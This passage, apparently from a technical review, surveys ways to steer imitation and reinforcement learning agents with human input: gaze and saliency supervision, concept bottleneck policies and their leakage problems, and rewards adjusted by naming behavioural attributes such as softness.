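The agent's success depends on how it receives the map. Multiplying the image by the map, which darkens unimportant areas, lowered average success to 36%, ten points lower than with the plain image. With the map alone, it was 5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that different scenes can look too similar after masking. A mask can also hide something the agent needs, as with Ex-AGIL.

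The content of the saliency maps seems to matter, since giving the agent a different description of the image, either a map of distances or one of surface angles, didn't consistently help. A saliency model without task-specific clicks highlighted the robot's arm, the most conspicuous object, and missed the drawer handle.

Liang and colleagues switched to imitation learning for tests on a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations and ten marked frames for each of four tasks. The robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts with saliency maps and in 14 without them.

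### Recording where people look

Clicking takes time, but an expert who demonstrates a task is already looking at the screen. In GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues record the expert's gaze with an eye tracker and train the agent by imitation. They mark each point of gaze with a blurred spot and add weaker, wider spots for the points just before and after it. The later points are available because the agent trains on recordings, and they help because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important.

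The program also computes a map from the network's last image-processing layer. It averages the strength of the activations at each position, converts the averages into shares that add up to one, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The total loss is

L = L_BC + λ · average of (network's map − gaze map)²

where L_BC is the ordinary loss for failing to copy the expert's action. At test time, the agent doesn't need gaze data.

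The theoretical argument for GABRIL rests on an assumption about people. Let s stand for the things that should determine the action, such as the traffic light, and t for everything else, such as the brake light on the dashboard. The assumption is

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

Here g is the gaze, and "do" means deliberately setting s and t to particular values. In words, changing the irrelevant things doesn't change where the expert looks. If the network's features could be worked out from the gaze map alone, its action wouldn't depend on the irrelevant things either.

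Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that neither condition holds exactly. Experts get distracted, and a driver who glances at the dashboard puts the brake light inside the gaze map. The network also needs more than the gaze to choose the right action, since knowing that the driver looked at the traffic light doesn't reveal its colour. The argument therefore gives a reason the loss might help, but no guarantee that the agent will ignore the brake light.

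In the experiments, people played 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total. GABRIL's scores were on average 13.0% higher than those of behaviour cloning. OREO, a method that finds objects in the image and hides them at random during training, achieved the same improvement without gaze data. Combining the two methods raised the improvement to 21.9%, so gaze did add something. The 179% figure in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's improvement with those of rival methods and isn't an increase in score.

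Banayeeanzade and colleagues then added a misleading cue to the images by showing the player's previous action. GABRIL's advantage over behaviour cloning grew to 27.1%, while OREO's was 11.3%, but both GABRIL and behaviour cloning did worse than they had without the cue. In *DemonAttack*, behaviour cloning fell from 734 points to 263 and GABRIL from 1,123 to 437. Gaze reduced the damage from the cue but didn't undo it in most games, as GABRIL with the cue scored lower than behaviour cloning without it in 11 of the 15.

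An adaptation of ViSaRL, which adds a saliency map to the input, scored 11.8% below behaviour cloning in the normal games. The same idea had helped in Meta-World, but the learning method, the tasks and the source of the maps were all different, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrasting results.

In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method, so the comparison doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

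### Twelve thousand demonstrations with gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test on real robots. In it, 20 people controlled a two-armed robot through a screen and gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, while their gaze was recorded directly on the robot's camera image. The agent again learns by imitation. It is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

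This kind of network divides an image into patches and gives each one a share of its attention, a set of weights that controls how much each patch contributes to the next stage of processing. GazeAct compares these shares, S, with the shares of gaze on the same patches, G:

L = L_action + λ · Σ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose 80% of the gaze falls on a cup and 10% on each of two other patches, while the network gives the cup 20% of its attention and the other patches 40% each. The divergence is 0.83, and it falls to 0.03 if the network's shares change to 70%, 15% and 15%.

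Pani and colleagues ran 100 trials per method on each of 18 tasks. The gaze-trained policy did better on every task, raising average success from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. With a second network, success on six tasks rose from 45.2% to 55.7%.

A penalty on attention might help simply by spreading attention out or concentrating it, whatever the target. Pani and colleagues tested this on six tasks by replacing the real gaze with substitutes:

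| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention to every patch | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a general-purpose model | 67.2% |
| Real human gaze | 73.5% |

The first two substitutes lowered success, so the locations people looked at carried useful information. Predicted gaze provided just over half of the gain from real gaze, and new recordings didn't require an eye tracker. The real gaze wasn't perfect either. An operator looks at one camera view at a time, so the program has to find the matching points in the others. It failed for about 29% of the targets in the right wrist camera and 21% in the left. In those cases it used the centre of the image, which did harm when Pani and colleagues used it as the target throughout.

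The gain also depends on keeping λ, the weight on matching human gaze, small. With λ at 0.001, average success on the six tasks was 73.5%. At 0.01 it was 58.0%, slightly worse than without gaze, and at 10 it fell to 38.0%. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that a weight of 0.001 worked best. The network presumably matched human gaze most closely at the largest weight, yet it performed worst. Part of the reason is that such a large penalty outweighs the loss for choosing the right movement. But people can also look at the right place for reasons that don't suit the network, and a close match isn't a good goal in itself.

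### A model that does the marking

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses no human marks. It shows a sample of frames from each demonstration to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model summarises the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds and tracks these objects, and the model then selects the ones that mattered for the expert's action. For example, it might keep a pedestrian on the road and drop one on the pavement.

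The program turns the selected objects into a saliency map and penalises network activity outside the marked areas. Like the loss from Ross and colleagues, it does not penalise how activity is distributed among the selected objects. The agent learns by imitation, as in GABRIL and GazeAct.

On the driving data from GABRIL, AutoFocus-IL raised the score from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. It beat the best method that used human gaze by about two points in each case. These margins are smaller than the standard errors of its own scores (3.9 and 2.8), so automatic marks seem to have done about as well as gaze.

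Marking the right objects produced only part of the gain. In the full method, the map also contains fading traces of where the objects were in the previous four frames. Without these traces, the score on familiar routes was 49.8, just two points above behaviour cloning. Gong and colleagues think the traces help because they fill in for objects the detector misses in a single frame. The experiment doesn't test this explanation against others, such as that the traces show how an object moves.

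Tests on a real robot arm gave clearer evidence about distraction. The arm had to lift a carrot or pull a pot, with or without irrelevant objects in the background. Behaviour cloning lifted the carrot in five of ten attempts without the extra objects, but in only one of ten with them. AutoFocus-IL lifted it in seven of ten attempts with or without them. In the pot task, adding the objects reduced AutoFocus-IL's successes from eight to six and behaviour cloning's from two to none. The trials were few, but they tested the effect of distraction by changing the scene and observing what the robot did.

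The vision-language model supplies general knowledge about what matters in a task, but not facts that only the user knows, such as that the blue cup is fragile. It also uses only the first frame of each stretch of video to identify what matters, so it may miss a pedestrian who steps onto the crossing a moment later.

### Better diagnoses from the same wrong places

The explanation given for all of these methods is that the marks direct the model to the right part of the image, so it performs better when the rest changes. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected to confirm this when they tested both parts of the explanation on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

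The images for one task, detecting an enlarged heart, came from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the first source, and in the test set 90% came from the second. A network that learned to recognise the source would therefore do well in training and badly in the test. Earlier studies had found that such networks used the patient's shoulder, so the mask covered the edges of the image. In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the misleading cue was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. For this task, experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

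They compared the loss from Ross and colleagues with several alternatives. GradMask penalises the gradients of the difference between the two answers. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal activations, which is similar to EXPAND's invariance loss. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell scrambled from intact images by the first network's activations, and trains the first network to make them harder to tell apart. The simplest alternative trains only on scrambled images.

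The table gives accuracy and overlap for each task. Accuracy is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.50. Overlap measures how closely the pixels the network is most sensitive to match the expert's mask, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Heart: accuracy | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
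|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Loss from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The masks often improved accuracy, by a large margin for pneumonia. But for both hearts and pneumonia, the most accurate method had slightly less overlap than the network without a mask. GradMask had the best overlap for pneumonia but performed no better than chance. Accuracy and overlap had risen together in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on real X-rays.

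Masks could also do harm when the misleading cue was absent from both training and test images. In that case, ActDiff reduced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia, while GradMask made almost no difference. Adding a mask is therefore risky for a developer who doesn't know whether a shortcut exists, and the size of the risk depends on the method.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a detector learned from the area inside the mask can also respond to something outside it. A misleading cue can lie inside the mask too. They tested only small medical datasets with severe shifts, and they caution against concluding that a network's attention is never related to how well it generalizes. Even so, their results show that a network doesn't necessarily use the marked region just because its accuracy rose after a mask was added, or work in a new hospital just because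 its map agrees with the expert.

### Moving the tunnel

Alternatively, the networks in the X-ray results may have learned to rely on better evidence, and the saliency maps failed to show it. Tests on game-playing agents give some reason to distrust the maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of these claims had additional or more direct experimental support.

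In *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which led to a well-known claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the tunnel sideways. If the claim were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But the area's brightness changed with the tunnel's position, even when they also moved the ball and paddle, so the map did not show a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

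In the maze game *Amidar*, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. The changes reduced the agents' reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed nearly the same. Two agents can therefore have similar maps and behave differently, which may partly explain why EXPAND's attention-matching baseline failed.

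Changing the scene gives better evidence than inspecting a map, because it tests directly whether an irrelevant object affects the action. Some of the robot and game experiments did this. The carrot experiment supports the claim that marks protect against clutter, while the added indicator in Atari supports it only partly. In GazeAct's trials, success rose by 10.0 points in scenes with unfamiliar positions, altered objects or new distractors, and by 11.0 points in familiar scenes. If gaze helped mainly by teaching the robot to ignore distractions, the gain should have been larger in the altered scenes. Gaze may help at least as much by showing the network where small objects and grasping points are, which is useful in any scene.

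### Errors with no place in the image

Some misleading cues can't be marked on an image. For example, one hospital's scanner may produce slightly brighter images than another's. The misleading cue is then in every pixel, including those that show the heart, so a mask around the heart doesn't remove it.

Other cues are temporal. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with agents that receive several recent frames and learn to repeat their previous action. This works well on recordings because experts usually continue what they were doing. In a related case, which *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the inertia problem, a driving agent learns from its speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped, and it may never set off again. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed for such errors. A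 driver waiting at a junction looks at the traffic light just before and just after it changes, so the gaze map is the same whether the correct action is to wait or go.

Researchers have found separate remedies for several of these problems, but according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a remedy for one also works for another. The general alternative is to let the agent act and ask the expert for the correct action in the situations it encounters, which takes far more of the expert's time than recording a gaze. If the stationary car could use spoken advice, a passenger could also tell it that the light is green.

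## What changes when an agent must decide through named concepts?

If a passenger tells a stationary car that the light is green, the remark helps only if the car's policy has somewhere to put it. A concept bottleneck provides a place by splitting the policy into two parts:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The first part, g, turns the camera image into a short list of concept values, such as 0.9 for "light is green" and 0.1 for "pedestrian waiting". The second part, f, uses only this list, not the image, to choose the action. Researchers first studied this design in image classifiers, where f outputs a label such as a bird's species.

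Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the standard loss for training such an agent:

L = L_RL + λ · L_C

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and L_C measures how far the concept values are from a person's labels. For a yes-or-no concept that the person has labelled true, L_C is usually −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability. If "pedestrian waiting" is labelled true, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a prediction of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20. L_C is the only term that trains the concept values to match their names, because L_RL falls whenever the agent earns more reward, whatever the values mean.

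The bottleneck lets a person label concepts during training, delete a concept so that the agent can't use it, or attach a reward to one. She can also overwrite a wrong concept value while the agent is acting. To test overwriting, Ye and colleagues first changed concept values at random with a probability of 20%, which greatly reduced the agents' reward. Restoring the true values, one concept after another, raised it again.

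Overwriting a value also helps locate a fault, which a "bad" label can't do. If the car drives on and the value for "pedestrian waiting" is wrong, the error is in g. If all the values are right and the car still drives on, either f has learned the wrong rule or the list lacks a concept f needs.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which have several bottlenecks in a row. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that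 a person can read.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. SCoBots averaged 17.2, conventional deep agents 16.4 and a human player 14.6. The deep agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible. Delfosse and colleagues traced a SCoBot's decision through its decision tree and found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

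This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. The shortcut never failed during training, so reinforcement learning didn't correct it.

To check the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play, including the deep agents with the sensible saliency maps. The researchers fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent without it.

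| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep agent | 16.4 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still plays successfully |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so nobody could have identified the better agent from its score in the ordinary game. The bottleneck made the shortcut readable but didn't prevent it, and a person still had to read the tree and recognise the problem. Delfosse and colleagues supplied this guidance themselves, and their program read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory.

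Deleting concepts can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 97.1 with all concepts and 69.0 with a reduced set that left out the fighters' past positions and speeds, among other things.

Attaching a reward to a concept is the gentler option. The added reward is a weighted sum of concept values:

R = Σ α · g

where g is a value such as the distance between paddle and ball, and α is a weight that the person chooses, negative for a penalty. In Pong, a reward for staying level with the ball cut the average wait for a beginner's winning shot from about 2,200 steps to 820. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent. In a skiing game, however, a reward for being near the next pair of flags produced an agent that stopped between them. Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for speed, after which the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance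 and −4,336 for a human. A reward written in named concepts is easier to repair than one written in pixels, but an agent can exploit it just as well.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar shortcuts in other Atari games, mostly by making the games easier, for example by stopping all the cars on the road a chicken has to cross. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games, while every type of agent did worse overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. Named concepts therefore remove shortcuts that depend on appearance, but shortcuts in how objects move remain until someone finds them.

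### Fewer labels, and labels from other models

A robot can't read concepts from its camera the way a program can read them from a game's memory, so g usually has to learn from labelled images. The earlier method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison needs the true concepts for every state the agent visits in training, which came to between 1 and 15 million labels per task, more than any person can supply.

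LICORICE spreads a small budget of labels over several rounds. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random sample of the states it visits, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Several concept models trained on the labels so far predict the concepts in these states, and the annotator labels the states where the models disagree most. If three of five models predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The algorithm then trains g on all the labels, freezes it, and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy reaches new parts of the game, and the next round of labels covers them.

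| Task | Concepts per state | States labelled with LICORICE | States labelled without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | 4 million |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 12 | 300 | 4 million |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million |

With these budgets, LICORICE earned nearly as much reward as an agent that received the true concepts directly. Its concept predictions were clearly worse than those of the unlimited method only in Pong. Each part of the procedure mattered most in a different task. With a single round of labelling, reward in the pole-balancing task fell to 53% of the maximum. Without random thinning of frames, reward in the door task fell to 78%, and without selection by disagreement, reward in the obstacle task fell to 58%.

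Labeling takes more work than the number of labeled states suggests, because an annotator has to give a value for every concept in each state. For Pong, 5,000 states with 7 concepts each require 35,000 values, many of them positions with hundreds of possible answers. The labels in these experiments came from the games' own data, so the results don't show how fast or how accurately people would supply them.

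Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the images. The agents reached 83% of the maximum reward in the door task and 88% in the obstacle task, but less than 25% in the other three. GPT-4o gave the wrong value for 82% of the concepts it labelled in Boxing and 87% in Pong, where it had to report exact positions and sometimes speeds.

Yes-or-no questions suit these models better. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a robot that heats bread, stores food, and prepares cola and coffee. A language model proposes concepts such as "bread inside microwave", people review the list, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 judges whether each concept holds in every training image. A small network learns to give the same answers, and a decision tree uses them to choose the robot's next skill. The robot learns from an expert's choices of skill, without rewards, and doesn't need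 the large model after training.

Wen and colleagues measured how much of each task the system completed before its first wrong choice of skill. They compared it with a vision-language model that chose the skills directly. When the system also had the concept values from the previous step, it averaged 95% for storing fruit and snacks (against 43% for the vision-language model), 85% for bread (against 68%), 95% for cola (against 20%) and 37% for coffee (against 5%). The coffee task depends on small visual details, and its results varied widely between runs.

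In one of the errors, the bread was already in the microwave, but the network gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the door. When Wen and colleagues overwrote this value with 1, the tree correctly chose to close the door. The correction needed no retraining, but it applied only to that moment, and the network could make the same mistake on the next image.

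Labels from a model are still less reliable than labels from an expert. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in image classifiers. An expert labels a small share of the images, and a statistical model extends these labels to images that a vision-language model represents similarly. Expert labels for as little as 1% of the images made the concepts more accurate than those learned from the vision-language model alone.

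For some concepts, a program can replace labels. Designers have usually hand-written the function that decides whether one object is to the "left" of another, although the meaning of "left" can differ between games. *GRAIL* (2026) has language models write these functions instead.

### When the list is too short

Suppose the car's list has no concept for "pedestrian waiting". An empty crossing and one with a pedestrian waiting then produce identical values, so f must output the same action for both, and more training can't change that.

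Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest difference in the Q-value of any action between two states with the same concept values, and let γ be the discount factor for future rewards. Then

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V* is the value under the best possible policy and V_c the value under the best policy that uses only the concepts. If driving on has a Q-value of 8 at the empty crossing and −20 at the occupied one, ε is at least 28. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 5,600, far more than the car could lose at one junction. The formula therefore guarantees little unless ε is close to zero, but it does identify which concepts matter: those that separate states in which the same action has very different consequences.

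Their algorithm selects such concepts from a longer list of candidates. It needs estimates of the Q-values, so someone has to train an ordinary agent first. When the concepts were perfectly accurate and it selected a quarter of the candidates, it beat three simpler selection rules in four of five tasks, by 159% in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. It did poorly in Pong. It can't select a concept that isn't on the list, so a person has to teach the agent any concept that is missing.

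Both the number of concepts and the accuracy of their predictions limit an agent's performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole agents with only two concepts never scored above 38, and agents whose concept predictions were 85% accurate never scored above 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77.

### When the labels are wrong

Some inaccuracy comes from the labels themselves. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong concept labels reduced the performance of image classifiers by 25% in some cases. Tired or inconsistent annotators produce such labels, and so does ordinary data augmentation. If cropping removes a bird's beak from a photograph, the image keeps its "orange beak" label, and the network learns to predict orange beaks in images that don't show them.

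Penaloza and colleagues assume only that a label is better than the network's own guess, not that it is correct. During training, the network draws a guess from its predicted probabilities and learns from the label only if the two differ. If the network gives the label probability p, the update is proportional to 1 − p under the ordinary loss and to (1 − p)² under the new one. This halves the update at p = 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.25, but only reduces it from 0.9 to 0.81 at p = 0.1, so a wrong label that the network confidently contradicts keeps nearly its full effect. The new loss still did better than the ordinary one on three sets of images, with and without added label errors.

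A more drastic remedy is to keep unreliable concepts out of the decision. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a policy to reconstruct concepts from a vision-language model as a side task, and reward it for accurate reconstruction to encourage it to explore relevant objects. The policy was robust to errors in the concepts, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. But the policy's actions no longer depend only on the named concept values, so a person can't correct a decision by overwriting a value.

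### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept value can be accurate and still mislead. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise men in photographs and encodes the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". This is concept leakage. In information-theoretic terms, a concept leaks information about the task if

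I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's value for it, Y the correct answer, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other.

The two-part loss encourages leakage. Suppose the car's list again lacks a concept for the traffic light. The network could give "pedestrian waiting" a value of 0.93 when the light is red and 0.97 when it is green. Both values count as "yes" and add almost nothing to the concept loss, but f can learn to infer the light's color from the difference. If a passenger then overwrites the value with 1 to confirm the pedestrian, she also erases the information about the light. This is why, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes, correcting a concept in a leaky model can make its answers worse.

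Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, so researchers test for it in other ways. One sign of leakage is that a model performs better with its own concept values than any model could with the true ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still performs well must be passing information through its concept values in some other way. A model that learned its concepts without human labels leaked strongly in these tests.

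*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to remove the decimals by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. Developers can also train g and f separately, so that the task loss never changes the concept values. LICORICE does this by freezing g while f learns from rewards, and in SCoBots the reward can't change the fixed formulas.

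These remedies reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, since the leaked information may be what the list lacks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bird-species classifiers that had only 22 named concepts. A strict model, whose f was trained on the true concepts, was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values in its bottleneck was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

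To keep such a model correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss, which measures errors on the task after the program has replaced all the named concepts with their true values, so the model has to learn to use corrections. Several leaky models that had hardly improved when someone corrected their concepts did improve once they were trained with this loss. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species with the strict model, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the strict model.

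This is good evidence that leakage and correction can coexist in image classification, but weaker support for unnamed values in an agent like the one in Pong. Deleting the opponent worked in Pong because the opponent's position couldn't affect the decision any other way. With 500 unnamed values, the network could encode that position again, and a person reading the list of concepts wouldn't find it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

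## How can a person correct behaviour by naming the quality that should change?

A person can check a concept such as "pedestrian waiting" in a single image because it is true or false at one moment. Judging how softly a robot moves requires more than one frame, because softness depends on how its feet come down over several steps. A named quality that describes a whole stretch of behaviour, such as softness, is called a behavioural attribute.

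Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, built rewards that people can adjust by naming the attribute they want changed. In their example, the owner of a household robot wants it to walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. The owner can't write a formula for a quiet but natural walk, and choosing between hundreds of pairs of clips is a slow way to ask for softer steps. With their method, the owner watches the robot, asks for more or less of an attribute, and watches again. The learned reward covers what the owner can't put into words, such as how to walk naturally with short steps.

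The robot's builder first has to teach the system what "soft" means. Guan and colleagues developed two ways to do this.

### Scoring every clip

In the first version, RBA-Global, the builder ranks a set of recorded clips by each attribute. A network then learns to score clips with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here models which of two clips is softer rather than which is better. A clip's softness score is the sum of the network's outputs for every state in it. The network also receives the attribute as an input, either as a position in a list or as an encoded phrase, so it can also score step size.

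To guide the robot's movement with these scores, a second network learns a reward r(s | v), where v is a list of target scores, such as 4 for softness and 1 for step size. This stage needs no more human labels. The program draws three clips at random, uses the scores of the first as the target, and labels whichever of the other two is closer to the target as better. If the target is (4, 1), a clip with scores of (3, 1) is at a distance of 1 and a clip with (0, 4) is at a distance of 5, so the program labels the (3, 1) clip as better. After many such comparisons, the network should give the most reward to behaviour that matches whatever target it receives.

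The owner never sees the scores. The program finds her target by binary search, which tries the middle of the possible range and discards half of it after each answer. The range starts at the lowest and highest scores among the builder's clips. Suppose softness runs from −8 to 8 and the owner would be happy with about 5:

| Round | Softness shown | Owner's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
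| 1 | 0 | "Softer" | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | "Softer" | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | "Less soft" | 4 to 6 |

Three answers shrink the range from 16 points to 2, and the robot next walks with a target of 5. The search is fast because it treats every answer as correct. If the owner says "softer" by mistake in round 3, the range becomes 6 to 8, and a plain binary search can't get back to 5.

### Editing the last clip

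RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because its target contains one number per attribute. The second version, RBA-Local, uses no scores. Its reward depends on the clip the owner has just seen, the attribute she named and the direction of the change. The builder supplies pairs of clips in which the second differs from the first by the smallest noticeable change in one attribute. Training again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, here to give the second clip in each pair a higher total reward than other clips, which the program picks at random from the dataset. Some of these differ too much from the first clip in the named attribute, some hardly differ in it, and some differ in another attribute, so the network learns to reward mainly a small change in the requested direction.

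This version can in principle handle any number of attributes, but it approaches the target in small steps, while binary search can take larger ones. Its training data are also harder to collect. A ranking can be learned from any varied set of clips, but here the builder has to find pairs that differ in just one respect, and people may disagree about what counts as the smallest noticeable change.

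### Twenty targets in each task

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on nine attributes in four simulated tasks. For a walking robot, the attributes were step size and softness, and for an arm lifting an object, they were speed and instability. For a car changing lanes, they were sharpness of steering and distance to the following vehicle. For a snake, they were the width of its bends, its compression and its speed. In each task, the system had to reach 20 target behaviours that weren't in the dataset. An attempt failed if it took more than 500 pieces of feedback.

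The baseline learned a reward from choices between clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. Guan and colleagues strengthened it by letting it select its next behaviour from a large stock of ready-made clips, so it didn't have to retrain a policy after each answer. The table gives the success rate and the average number of answers in successful attempts.

| Method | Lane change | Arm | Snake | Walker |
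|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global, listed attributes | 95%, 4.0 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.2 | 100%, 3.8 |
| RBA-Global, encoded phrases | 100%, 3.1 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.4 | 95%, 3.8 |
| RBA-Local, listed attributes | 70%, 7.1 | 70%, 12.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 95%, 5.5 |
| RBA-Local, encoded phrases | 90%, 5.8 | 80%, 10.8 | 60%, 4.2 | 90%, 5.2 |
| Choices between clips | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, no average | 100%, 84.6 |

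Naming attributes took roughly 3 to 12 answers, while choosing between clips took about 85 to 162. The low counts for RBA-Global are about what binary search should achieve, because a behaviour counted as a success if it fell within a tolerance of roughly a fifth to a tenth of each attribute's range, and three or four halvings are enough to reach that precision. With a tolerance five to ten times tighter, the success rate fell to between 55% and 80% for RBA-Global with listed attributes, and to between 5% and 35% for the baseline.

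The baseline reached every target in lane changing and walking, so the attributes reduced the number of labels needed in these two tasks but could not improve the success rate. RBA-Local reached fewer targets than the baseline in both. RBA-Global reached more targets than the baseline only in the arm and snake tasks, where it also needed fewer labels.

Both versions often failed at the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failed attempt, RBA-Global raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps didn't get longer and the search got stuck. The first network still scored extreme clips accurately, so Guan and colleagues attributed the problem to the second network, which has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target. RBA-Local sometimes repeated the clip it was supposed to edit, for instance when a robot taking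 large steps had to walk more softly.

The experiments used a simulated trainer instead of people. It compared each behaviour with the target using hand-written measures, which for softness were the robot's speed and how fast its feet landed. A real owner may mean something else by "soft", and her idea of it may change once she has seen the robot try to walk softly.

### When the builder's labels pay off

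The answers in the table are in addition to the builder's labels. To learn two attributes, RBA-Global needed about 200 labelled clips and RBA-Local about 200 pairs. If giving one of these labels takes as much effort as choosing between clips, RBA-Global saves more effort than its labels required after two users in lane changing, where it saves about 158 answers per user, and after three in walking, where it saves about 81.

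The two kinds of label aren't equivalent, though, because a choice between clips is one judgement about two clips, while a labelled clip has a place in a ranking of all 200. Sorting 200 clips by comparing two at a time takes at least log₂(200!), or about 1,245, comparisons. Two attributes take about 2,490, and the method then reduces total labelling only from the 16th user in lane changing and the 31st in walking. If the builder can rate each clip on each attribute instead, 400 ratings are enough, and the reduction starts with the third user in lane changing and the fifth in walking. The experiment took its rankings from automatic measures, so it doesn't show which estimate is closer.

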